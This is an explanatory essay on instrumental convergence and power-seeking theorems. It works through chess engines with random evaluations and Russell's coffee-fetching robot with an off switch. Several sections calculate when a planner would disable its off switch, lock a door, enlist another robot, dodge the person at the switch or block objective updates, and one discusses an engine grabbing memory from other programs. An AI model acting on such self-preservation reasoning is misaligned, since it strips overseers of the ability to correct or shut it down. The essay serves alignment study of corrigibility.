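In May 2023, Turner added a note to his own post, *The More Power At Stake*, calling it beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He writes that reward functions are not goals and that the policies we get from training are not optimal. In training, the reward usually just determines how the algorithm adjusts the network. A trained network may never represent the reward, let alone choose actions to maximize it.

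Ngo had pressed Turner on this years earlier, arguing that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so studying optimal policies could mislead people about the agents we actually build. Turner compared his models to the spherical cows of physics, which are a reasonable place to start before adding the details that matter. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite weight, so the apparent prediction that it would roll downhill was really a prediction that the bottom of the hill would fall into its event horizon.

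Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen to him had made his own work much less impactful. But he still thought the theorems show something interesting about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", where the ontology is the set of categories an agent uses to describe the world when it plans.

A planner with a written cost has both of these. The cost function is an internal utility function with its sign reversed, and the encoder and world model supply the categories. Turner's main reason for disavowing the theorems doesn't apply to this planner, because it uses the function to choose its actions. Its search may still miss the best plan. Turner and Tadepalli had addressed this in a 2022 paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, which covers decision-makers from optimal to random. They found that many are retargetable,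 roughly meaning that changing their goal can redirect them to different outcomes, and that retargetability is enough to produce tendencies to seek power.

A planner is clearly retargetable, because an engineer can swap its cost function without changing the rest. But the tendency again holds for most of the targets an engineer could give it, not necessarily all.

### Randomly chosen desires

Philosophers have tested instrumental convergence with fewer assumptions about the environment. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each way the world could be a number for how well it satisfies her desires. Gallow draws these numbers at random, independently for each world. The average is the same for every world, and the probabilities are symmetric around it.

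If Sia makes a single decision between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. This doesn't contradict the camera example, because there the first flip determines how many choices come later. A similar bias appears when Gallow considers a series of decisions. Suppose Sia sees five prizes, one each day, and can take the day's prize and stop or wait for the next. If the values are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so she waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

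Gallow finds two other biases. The first is toward actions that leave less to chance. If the desires follow the same normal distribution for each world, the expected utility of an action $A$ varies in proportion to

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. This is 1 for an action with a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds. The certain action's expected utility is more spread out, so it is more often the best of several options, and also more often the worst. The bias can be small. In one illustration with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

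Sia's other bias is toward keeping her current desires. If she keeps them, she can pick whichever of two prizes she now likes better, while with new desires she would always pick the first. She may also care about the change itself, so Gallow treats getting the first prize with new desires as a separate outcome. If the values of the three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes are available only if she keeps them.

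Sia is biased toward the possibility of more choices, even at the risk of having none, rather than toward staying alive. In Gallow's example, she chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. If she commits to a complete plan in advance, she is much more likely to play, because far more plans begin with playing.

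Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that it gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. This is a fair conclusion about random desires. But it assumes that desires for different worlds are independent, which makes them very unlike any cost function an engineer would write. A cost based on distance to a target, for example, gives similar values to similar states, so we can infer a lot about the values of nearby states from the value of one.

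Gallow also insists that each world should include the action Sia took. If she wants to calculate digits of $\pi$, she might prefer not to take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms, and we shouldn't assume that preference away. A planner can have such a preference only if its state includes the action or its cost function depends on it. If its cost depends only on predicted states, the break matters only through the states that follow, such as having fewer digits at the end.

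### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. Like Gallow, Tarsney considers an expected-utility maximizer with a random utility function, but doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. The probability distribution only has to treat all outcomes alike, leave every range of values possible, and assign zero probability to complete indifference. Tarsney doubts the argument that optimization forces agents to maximize expected utility, but assumes that they do. A planner satisfies this assumption by construction, at least if its search is good enough.

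On this account, an agent's power depends on the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other, although it may be indifferent. If the larger set also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it will almost certainly choose the larger set.

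Survival fits this account if a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. The camera agent can't, because it has to flip a pixel at every step and so can never produce the frozen image that follows death. To compare being alive with being dead, we therefore have to relabel outcomes, as Turner did. Tarsney proves that if one position's options include a relabeled copy of another's, the first position is at least as likely to be chosen. But it may be no more likely, even if it offers other options too. In one example, a random agent is equally likely to pick a single lottery or a choice between two others, because the second of those beats the single lottery only when the first does too.

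Many positions can't be ranked. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, and Tarsney's assumptions leave that open. So no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

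This problem largely goes away if we can read the agent's cost function, because we know whether the agent needs to avoid one bad outcome or improve its chance of one good outcome. But then we are predicting its behavior from its goal, and a general ranking by power adds little to the prediction.

Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do no better anywhere else, whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and less about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and closes off options such as a quiet private life. Even absolute power doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. For example, if friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

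Tarsney also considers agents averse to power-seeking itself, which might turn down even the most attractive opportunities to gain power. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an attraction to power seems just as likely as an aversion, so agents might still lean toward power on balance. This is plausible if preferences about actions are added to ordinary preferences about outcomes. But the tendency can disappear completely if the utility function can assign any number to any history of actions, as Turner's first case shows.

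### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Even a strong tendency to avoid shutdown would fall far short of the catastrophe many people worry about. Gallow and Thorstad both distinguish what would help an agent from what the agent will pursue. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is unlikely to try, because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

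Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that a wide range of agents will pursue some goal far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their theorems are about keeping options open. An agent could have more power in their sense and use it to save the whales. Gallow adds that eliminating humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

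Thorstad's 2024 paper also objects that these arguments assume a wise fool, an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. The 2026 paper supports this objection with an exchange in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, was asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do while carrying out a task, but this one shows that a machine can represent the relevant reasons.

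A planner with a fixed cost function might have a world model that predicts exactly why people would object to a plan, and how strongly. Those objections affect which plan it chooses only if they change the cost of the states it predicts.

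## A chess engine with a fixed evaluation of positions

Chess engines are planners with a written objective. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, writes that computers have played chess better than humans for at least 25 years. Carlini adds that until recently, designers who wanted a machine-learning model to play well had to give it the board, the rules for each piece and the goal. The board and the rules make up the engine's world model, which is perfectly accurate as long as everyone plays legally.

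### Search and evaluation

In the simplest design, an engine considers every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a fixed depth, counting each player's turn as one. It then scores the final positions with an evaluation function. According to *Research Re* (2024), the evaluation typically includes material, mobility, control of the center, king safety and pawn structure. Mobility is roughly the number of moves a player has available.

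If $e(s)$ is the evaluation of position $s$ from White's point of view, the engine works backward from the end of the tree:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}e(s) & \text{at the end of the tree},\\ \max_{s'}V(s') & \text{if White is to move},\\ \min_{s'}V(s') & \text{if Black is to move},\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the positions one move away. This procedure is called minimax. Suppose one of White's moves lets Black choose between positions scored $+3$ and $-5$, and another lets Black choose between $+1$ and $0$. Black would answer the first move with $-5$, so White plays the second and expects $0$. The evaluation is a cost with its sign reversed, as in the earlier planners, but here the world model includes an opponent.

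An engine that could search to the end of the game would need no evaluation. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) cites an estimate that such a search would take a computer 100 centuries from the starting position, even under very favorable assumptions. The engine therefore uses its evaluation as a proxy for winning.

If a strong engine plays an amateur, we can confidently predict that the engine will win. We usually can't predict its moves, since anyone who could do that unaided could play as well as the engine. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot has the opposite strengths. It specifies every action, but only because someone put the robot's whole policy into it beforehand. Our prediction that the engine will win depends on the engine searching deeply and on its evaluation being a decent guide to winning. If we reversed the sign of the evaluation, we would expect the amateur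 to win.

Evaluating only positions also restricts what the engine can prefer. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and the engine has to give that position the same score however it arose. (A full description of a position includes a few facts about the past, such as whether the king has moved, which rules out castling.) Chess therefore has the rejoining paths that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires.

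### Random evaluations

Beal and Smith (1994) had a chess engine score positions with random numbers instead of chess knowledge. With these scores, an engine that looks only one move ahead plays at random, but they found that the engine's strength rose rapidly as it searched deeper.

A deeper search also finds more checkmates, which could have explained the result, since Beal and Smith's engines scored finished games correctly as wins, losses or draws. Levene and Fenner explain in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values* that Beal and Smith controlled for this by letting the shallower engine recognize finished games as far ahead as the deeper one could. In *random evaluation perturbation factor*, a discussion among chess programmers, Gerd Isenberg describes from memory a similar control, in which an opponent that moved at random searched to the same depth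 but scored every unfinished position as zero. The opponent could find the same checkmates but still lost badly.

Programmers who tried random evaluations in their own engines got mixed results. In *Questions for the Stockfish team*, a forum thread from 2010, Robert Hyatt reported that the engine Crafty played well above 2,000 Elo with a purely random evaluation. Even without its search refinements, it stayed above 1,800, the level of a strong club player. In *Near-random movers*, Robert Pope reported that a random-evaluation engine beat an opponent called RandomMater by 600 Elo, or about 97% of the points. Pope's engine could find deep checkmates, though, so we can't attribute the whole margin to the random scores.

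Daniel Shawul was unconvinced. A random version of his engine, Scorpio, won only 6 of 300 games against a simple engine called TSCP. It gave away pieces, and Shawul thought it won only when it happened to find a checkmate that TSCP had missed. He suspected that Crafty's strength came from the order in which it examined moves.

Shawul's result is a good reason to doubt Hyatt's ratings, but it doesn't test Beal and Smith's claim. TSCP had a real evaluation, and random scores can be far worse than real ones while still being better than random moves. Álvaro Begué, another programmer in the thread, proposed a fairer match between an engine that returns random numbers and one that always returns zero and shuffles its moves, with both able to detect checkmate. This is essentially the control that Isenberg describes.

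### Why random scores favor mobility

Suppose White searches two turns ahead and has two moves, one leaving Black 10 replies and the other leaving Black 30. Each of the 40 resulting positions gets a random score. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so White avoids the move that allows the lowest of all 40 scores. Three times out of four, that is the move with 30 replies, so White chooses the move with 10.

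At a depth of three, White's own choices start to matter too. White picks the highest score after each reply, and the highest of many random numbers tends to exceed the highest of a few. In an example from Levene and Fenner, move $a$ leaves Black two replies and then gives White three moves, while move $b$ leaves Black three replies and then gives White two. Each final position scores 1 or 2 with equal probability. White is sure of a 2 only if one is available after every reply, which has a probability of

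$$\left(\tfrac78\right)^2=\tfrac{49}{64}\ \text{ for } a,\qquad \left(\tfrac34\right)^3=\tfrac{27}{64}\ \text{ for } b.$$

Of the 4,096 ways to assign the scores, $a$ does at least as well as $b$ in 3,691, and $b$ does at least as well as $a$ in 2,283. Both counts include the 1,878 ties. If the scores are fine-grained enough that ties almost never happen, White chooses $a$ about 75% of the time.

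Both moves lead to six final positions, so counting outcomes, as we did for the camera agent, would favor neither. In a game with an opponent, it matters who gets to choose among the outcomes. Levene and Fenner prove that White is more likely to choose one move over another if the first never gives Black more choices later on, never gives White fewer, and at some point gives Black fewer or White more. Their proof assumes that all positions at the same depth after a given move offer the same number of choices.

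The theorem explains why the engine ends up with mobility. To explain why it also wins more, Levene and Fenner have to assume that moves which restrict the opponent and preserve one's own choices tend to be good, which is reasonable for chess. They cite earlier work by Hartmann, who found a strong correlation between the number of choices players had per move and the share of games they won.

In *An Answer*, Beal (1994) expected the effect in essentially all games that people like to play, but thought Go would need an adjustment. In Go, both players can generally move to any empty point, so neither gains an advantage in mobility. Beal suggested adding the number of captured stones to the random score, but hadn't tried it.

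Deeper search doesn't always help, even in theory. Suppose one move leads to positions where both players always have two choices, and another leads to positions where both always have three. If the scores are random and finely graded, White prefers the two-choice branch 60% of the time at a depth of two, but the three-choice branch 56% of the time at a depth of three. Levene and Fenner (2023), in *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, show that an engine can keep switching like this as the search depth alternates between even and odd. In some games, deeper search even makes a correct move less likely. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, found this problem when the evaluation recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could recognize them at various levels.

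Beal and Smith's result is nonetheless a measured case of instrumental convergence in a working planner. An ordinary engine that seeks mobility is weaker evidence, because its designers may have put mobility into the evaluation, whereas the random engine had no such term. Chan Rasjid, a programmer in the 2010 thread, computed each random score from the position itself, so a given position always got the same score. His engine therefore had a fixed utility function over positions, chosen more or less arbitrarily, which is close to the situation the power-seeking theorems describe. Rasjid, who guessed his own rating at 1,400, had a hard time beating the engine, although it could also see checkmates and draws.

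As with those theorems, the tendency holds across random evaluations as a group, and individual evaluations can lack it. For example, an engineer could write an evaluation that subtracts a point for every move White has available, and an engine playing White would then favor positions that leave it few moves.

### Suicide chess and short horizons

A commenter under one of Turner's posts on power-seeking connected the random-evaluation experiments with suicide chess, in which a player wins by forcing the opponent to checkmate them. (The name more often refers to a game where players try to lose all their pieces.) The commenter said that the first half of a game looks much like ordinary chess, even though the goal is reversed. In both games, a player has to build a dominant position before they can force the opponent to do anything.

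This is plausible, though it is an observation about how people play that isn't backed by game records. An engine would behave this way only if its search or its evaluation captured the value of dominance. If an engineer tried to convert an ordinary engine to suicide chess by reversing the sign of its evaluation, which counts material, the engine would immediately give away pieces and soon be unable to force anything. To get the familiar opening struggle, the engineer would have to reverse the scores for checkmate and keep rewarding control of the board before that.

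The same commenter matched search depths to the three kinds of utility function in Turner's camera example. A random engine that looks one move ahead is like an agent with a utility function over action histories. Neither tends to keep its options open, because each legal move leads to exactly one scored position, just as each first flip led to the same number of histories. The commenter compared a two-turn search to rewards on states, where the tendency is mild, and the deepest possible search to utility over image histories, where it is very strong.

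The comparison works best for one-move search. At a depth of two, the random engine restricts Black's choices, but the number of choices White will have later doesn't affect its move. These engines all score positions, so they have the same domain and differ only in how far ahead they search. So even if we know that an evaluation is over states, we can't tell whether the engine will seek mobility until we know its search depth.

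### Why chess engines don't seize computers

Omohundro used a chess-playing machine to motivate his argument for basic AI drives. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a critical response, summarizes the worry: a system built to win at chess would threaten anything in its way, including people. A commenter on Shah's post objected that chess and Go programs had become superhuman and found plans that humans couldn't, yet none had tried to shut down other programs on its computer to get more resources for its search. The commenter doubted the value of a theory that couldn't explain this.

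Another commenter replied that a tree search would never find the option of shutting down other programs, though an evolutionary algorithm might. The tree contains only chess moves and the positions they lead to. Shutting down a program is not a chess move, and the memory it would free is not part of any position, so the search will never compare a plan that frees memory with one that doesn't, however deep it goes.

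A further reply described how a learning system could come to take memory from other programs anyway, using the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. If the programmer forgets to limit the memory used by the search tree, the computer may run out, and the operating system may respond by killing other programs. The search can then use the freed memory to look at more positions and choose better moves. If searching widely early in the game tends to trigger this and leads to more wins, training could reinforce the habit, even though AlphaZero would never have represented the other programs or had any information that they existed.

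The commenter conceded that AlphaZero's network might not detect the benefit, and thought the scenario was more likely in variants where the network directly controls how the tree grows. Nobody in the discussion reported an engine that had done this. A loose precedent came from tic-tac-toe, where an evolved program learned to create a board so large that its opponents crashed.

Both replies can be right, because they concern different processes. The search compares positions that the model predicts. Training responds to the results the program gets on a real computer, including effects of memory, heat, or anything else the model leaves out. An engine with a fixed evaluation and no further training has only the search, but for a learning engine, whatever affects the training score matters too. The commenter who raised the original objection replied that a programmer could prevent the scenario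 by capping the program's memory, and that reading the source code would be far more useful than philosophizing about goals.

The LessWrong post *Chess bots do not have goals* (February 2026) argues that it is odd to describe a chess bot as trying to win. The bot doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, bait weak players into mistakes or look for more games to win. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" if we consider only legal chess moves, but only a few of them would still look like that in the real world. According to the post, there is no reason to expect training on chess to produce one of those few.

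The post was partly a response to *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that uses chess to illustrate persistent pursuit of a goal. A MIRI staff member who had worked on the essay replied that chess systems are safe because they have very few possible outputs, not because they lack goals. One could list every move in advance and check that none is dangerous. The post's author answered that what matters is how narrow the training is. In the author's view, a language model trained to play chess could become good at it without acquiring any desire to win.

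The memory scenario is a problem for the staff member's test because every move the engine made would be on the approved list, and the damage would come from the computation behind the moves. But much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "goal". The author reserves it for systems whose behavior in the world at large has a simple description, while the staff member applies it to an engine that reliably wins on the board.

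An engine with a written evaluation function assigns values only to chess positions. The function takes a position as input, so it has no value for a room in which someone has knocked over the board. The question in the post, which is how training would extend the bot's utility function from chess positions to the real world, doesn't arise for this engine because its function has no such extension.

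A cost or evaluation can distinguish only between outcomes that the planner's world model represents as different. To make the engine seek memory through its own planning, an engineer would have to add memory to the state, add moves that could obtain it, and make the model predict that an engine with more memory plays better. Ordinary minimax cannot represent that prediction, because it assumes that each player will find the best move in the tree at every later turn. The engine will give up its queen to avoid checkmate, but it cannot plan to avoid being switched off, because its model, like the corridor robot's, has no switched-off state, and none of its moves would prevent a shutdown.

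## A coffee-fetching robot with an off switch

Unlike the chess engine, a coffee-fetching robot could have a model that includes a switched-off state and an action that prevents it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses such a robot to argue that a machine needs no survival instinct to protect itself, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Because we know the robot's cost function, we can work out what it will do about its switch without considering what most goals favor, which is the subject of the power-seeking theorems.

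### The 2019 exchange

In 2019, LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* transcribes the argument that followed on Facebook.

Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent whose actions move it between states and earn it rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the optimal solution includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the agent any hatred or desire for power.

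LeCun gave five replies. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Competent designers would also keep a way to add new terms when they saw bad behavior. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person. Finally, a second machine designed only to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

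Zador doubted that switching off the human was optimal. Humans might endanger the errand by retaliating or building robots to protect themselves, and an omnipotent robot could instead put a force field around its switch. Russell answered that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid. Zador was right that Russell's toy problem leaves out retaliation, but the force field would protect the human only by making the switch unusable, so Russell's objection to it holds.

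The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build a coffee robot that could kill without also teaching it that coffee isn't worth a human life. Russell replied that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time, because the standard approach to AI assumes that the objective is fixed and known. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw the change as an ordinary correction, like a change in the law.

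LeCun suggested that they agreed on the need for objectives that people can update. They disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. But the coffee argument applies to updates too. If the robot predicts that a new objective would lead it to fetch less coffee, it has the same reason to prevent the update as to prevent a shutdown.

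LeCun also objected that the AI systems of the time were trained in advance on an objective and then ran without using it, so they had no way to depart from what they had learned. This is a good reason not to apply Russell's argument directly to those systems, but the objection doesn't cover a planner, which computes its cost each time it chooses an action.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated much of the discussion, thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people can handle badly aligned objectives. He suspected that a 99.9% chance of success satisfied LeCun and Zador but not Russell. He also worried that more powerful agents would find it easier to exploit a flawed objective, and that people would have less time to correct it.

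### The cost of leaving the switch alone

Suppose that failing to deliver the coffee costs the robot 1 and delivering it costs 0. The robot predicts a 0.1 chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong. It can disable the switch first, at a cost of 0.02 in effort. Leaving the switch alone has an expected cost of $0.1\times1=0.1$, which is more than 0.02, so the robot disables it.

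The robot would leave the switch alone if disabling it took an effort of 0.2, or if the effort stayed at its original level and the chance of a shutdown were below 0.02. Russell's "however small" therefore holds only if disabling the switch takes no effort.

In general, the robot interferes when

$$(p-q)\,(C_{\text{off}}-C_{\text{on}})>d.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of a shutdown if the robot leaves the switch alone, and $q$ is the chance if it interferes. $C_{\text{off}}$ and $C_{\text{on}}$ are the costs it expects from then on if it is off or on, and $d$ is the cost of interfering. Zador's retaliation raises $q$. If there were a 0.15 chance that someone would catch the robot tampering and stop it, interfering would make a shutdown more likely. If the coffee machine were broken half the time, $C_{\text{on}}$ would be 0.5 and disabling the switch would be worth only 0.05, but that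 is still enough for the robot to disable it.

Now suppose the robot's world model, like the chess engine's, has no variable for the switch. Disabling the switch then has a predicted cost of 0.02 and no predicted benefit, so the robot will leave it alone even while someone is reaching for it.

This protection is less reliable if the robot learns its model from experience. The model might predict that one trip in ten fails when the route passes a certain desk, without representing the switch or the person at the desk. A detour that costs 0.02 would then look better than the direct route, and the robot would avoid the person who switches it off.

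### After the coffee arrives

LeCun's first reply is correct if the task ends on delivery. From then on, $C_{\text{off}}$ and $C_{\text{on}}$ are both zero, so the robot wouldn't disable the switch even if doing so added no cost. But the robot in our example disables its switch before it delivers the coffee, which is when someone who sees it rolling toward a sleeping cat needs the switch.

The answer also changes if the coffee has to stay on the desk. Suppose the cost is 1 if there is no coffee there at the end of the afternoon. Each hour there is a 5% chance that someone clears the cup away, and the robot can replace it at no cost if the robot is on. The robot has just arrived with the coffee, its off switch still works, and it predicts a 10% chance that someone will now switch it off for the day.

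With four hours left, a switched-off robot would fail with probability $1-0.95^4$, or about 0.185. Disabling the switch is therefore worth about 0.0185, slightly less than the effort of 0.02, so the robot leaves it alone. With five hours left, disabling the switch is worth about 0.0226, which exceeds the effort, so the robot disables it.

Uncertainty about whether the task is finished can have the same effect. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the example of the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which has to fill a cauldron. The broom gets no extra points for extra water. But if it maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability even when it is already 99.9% sure, perhaps by fetching more water in case there is a leak.

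Soares's argument depends on the use of those resources not lowering the agent's score, as is the case for a broom scored only on whether the cauldron is full. If the coffee robot has a 0.1% chance of having gone to the wrong desk, and could correct the mistake only while it is on, disabling the switch adds just 0.0001 to its expected score, so even a small penalty for effort would stop the robot from doing it.

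### Penalties for touching the switch

LeCun's second reply was to add safeguard terms. A penalty for disabling the switch would change the robot's original decision only if it exceeded 0.08, which would raise the total cost of disabling above 0.1.

A penalty of 0.1 would be enough here, but it would fail if the predicted chance of a shutdown rose above 0.12. That could easily happen if people noticed the robot misbehaving, which is when they would most need the switch. To work even when a shutdown is certain, the penalty has to exceed 0.98. If failure had a cost of 10 instead of 1, the penalty would have to exceed 9.98. So the engineer needs to know the most the robot could ever gain by disabling the switch.

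The robot may also have other ways to prevent a shutdown. If it can lock the door for 0.03 and there is no penalty for doing so, it will. It might also ask another robot to cut the wire. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2* similarly argued that an AI averse to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same aversion, just as someone who hates picking up insects may be glad to have someone else do it.

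The engineer can deal with the second robot by penalizing predicted states in which the switch doesn't work, no matter who cut the wire. This would also give the robot a reason to repair a broken switch. But it wouldn't prevent the robot from locking the door, since a switch in a locked room still works.

Another approach is to change the objective when someone presses the button. Soares considers an objective that rewards filling the cauldron while the button is off and suspending operations while it is on. But this gives the system a reason to control the button. If the coffee robot's objective penalized the effort of the trip but not suspension, its best plan would be to get someone to press the button. If the objective penalized suspension more than the trip, the robot would try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

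An engineer could adjust the objective so that the expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. According to Soares, the system then behaves as if the probability of a press were zero. It doesn't tamper with the button, but it will approve an update that deletes the button's code, and it has no reason to spend even 0.01 on repairs. Soares wanted a system that lets operators switch between objectives, has no incentive to influence their choice, and preserves their ability to choose. In 2017 he knew of no method that achieved all three.

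### When taking resources is optimal

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a similar result about resources. They divide the world into regions and define the agent's utility as the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility.

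Suppose the agent doesn't care about a region and can extract at least as many resources from it as the extraction uses. Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can reach in the other regions without extra resources. If the extracted resources would let it reach a utility above $u$, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If the agent does care about the region, but the region's state can change utility by at most $\Delta u$, the same conclusion follows when the resources allow a utility above $u+\Delta u$.

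This applies to any single utility function that meets the conditions, and it resembles our result about penalties. The coffee robot's best expected utility is $-0.1$ if it leaves the switch alone and $-0.02$ if it doesn't, so it will still interfere with the switch if it values leaving it alone at less than 0.08.

The theorem assumes that extra resources strictly raise the utility the agent can reach. If the coffee is on the desk and the task is over, no plan can do better, and the theorem doesn't apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a weaker theorem for cases where the resources may be useless. It shows only that some optimal plan takes them, while another equally good plan may leave them alone. Utility depends only on the final state, so effort lowers it only by using up resources. An engineer who penalizes effort directly is therefore outside the theorem's assumptions.

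A world made of bits illustrates the results. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy and use that energy to change another bit from 0 to 1. If it values 1s everywhere except in one region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of that region's bits. If it also values 1s in that region, it sets some of the bits there to 1 and burns nearly all the rest. So an agent can care about a region and still change it. In the same way, a cost that depends on the state of the off switch protects the switch only if the cost is lowest when the switch works.

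Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent with no concern for humans would probably strip Earth's biosphere because the biosphere is so rich in energy. That is an estimate of costs and benefits, which can't be derived from the theorem. They also acknowledge that their agent is outside the world it acts on, so they can model its death only crudely, by removing every action that has an effect.

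### Costs with a floor at zero

LeCun later gave a more general reassurance in a tweet reproduced in *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs*. He wrote that engineers minimize costs, which have a lower bound at zero, so minimizing them can't cause divergence "unless you're really stupid".

The coffee robot disables its off switch even though its cost can't fall below zero. That floor rules out a score that can improve forever, such as one point for every bucket of water.

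The post replies that trade-offs and limited resources will keep real costs above zero, and that planning backward from the remaining cost produces the usual instrumental convergence. The coffee robot, for example, can't reach zero cost, because it must either spend effort disabling the switch or risk being shut down. If it could deliver the coffee at zero cost and with no risk, it would gain nothing by disabling the switch. LeCun's claim therefore holds for tasks that a machine can finish perfectly, but such tasks are rare outside simulations.

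How much a planner will sacrifice to stay on depends more on the upper bound of its cost than on the lower bound. The coffee robot would never accept a cost above 1 to prevent a shutdown, because failure has a cost of only 1. The quadratic cost of the unstable control system also has a lower bound of zero but no upper bound, so that planner would accept any finite cost to stay on. LeCun's own 2022 design doesn't always keep cost at or above zero. As Byrnes quotes it in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, pleasure corresponds to "low or negative" cost.

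### A robot unsure of its objective

So far, the robot has known exactly what counts as success, and has treated a person at the switch as it would treat a power cut. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) changes both assumptions. Its robot maximizes a person's utility without being sure what the person wants. The robot can act immediately and bypass the switch, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

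Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to the coffee being worth 1 to the person and probability 0.1 to it being worth $-2$, perhaps because a doctor has told them to avoid caffeine. Acting immediately is worth $0.9-0.2=0.7$ on average. If the person knows which case is true and chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.9 on average, because they stop only the harmful delivery. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, even if disabling it carries no penalty.

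Now suppose that the person presses the switch at random one time in ten. Waiting is worth only $0.9\times0.7=0.63$, so the robot does better by acting immediately. The chance of a shutdown is 0.1 in both cases, but the robot can learn something about the coffee from a press only in the first case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\},$$

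where $U$ is the value of the action to the person and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it. They prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person always chooses correctly, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of $U$, waiting is optimal only if the person makes no mistakes.

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $0.9-1.1\varepsilon$, so the robot waits if the person errs less than about 18% of the time. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the coffee is welcome, it waits only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. Acting without waiting can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic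 Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

For the robot to defer in this way, its model has to include what the person wants as a hidden part of the state, and the person's decision has to depend on that preference in the model. The cost function can still be explicit and fixed, with the hidden preference as one of its inputs. Averaging several possible cost functions isn't enough, because a robot that can't learn more about the true one behaves exactly as it would with the average.

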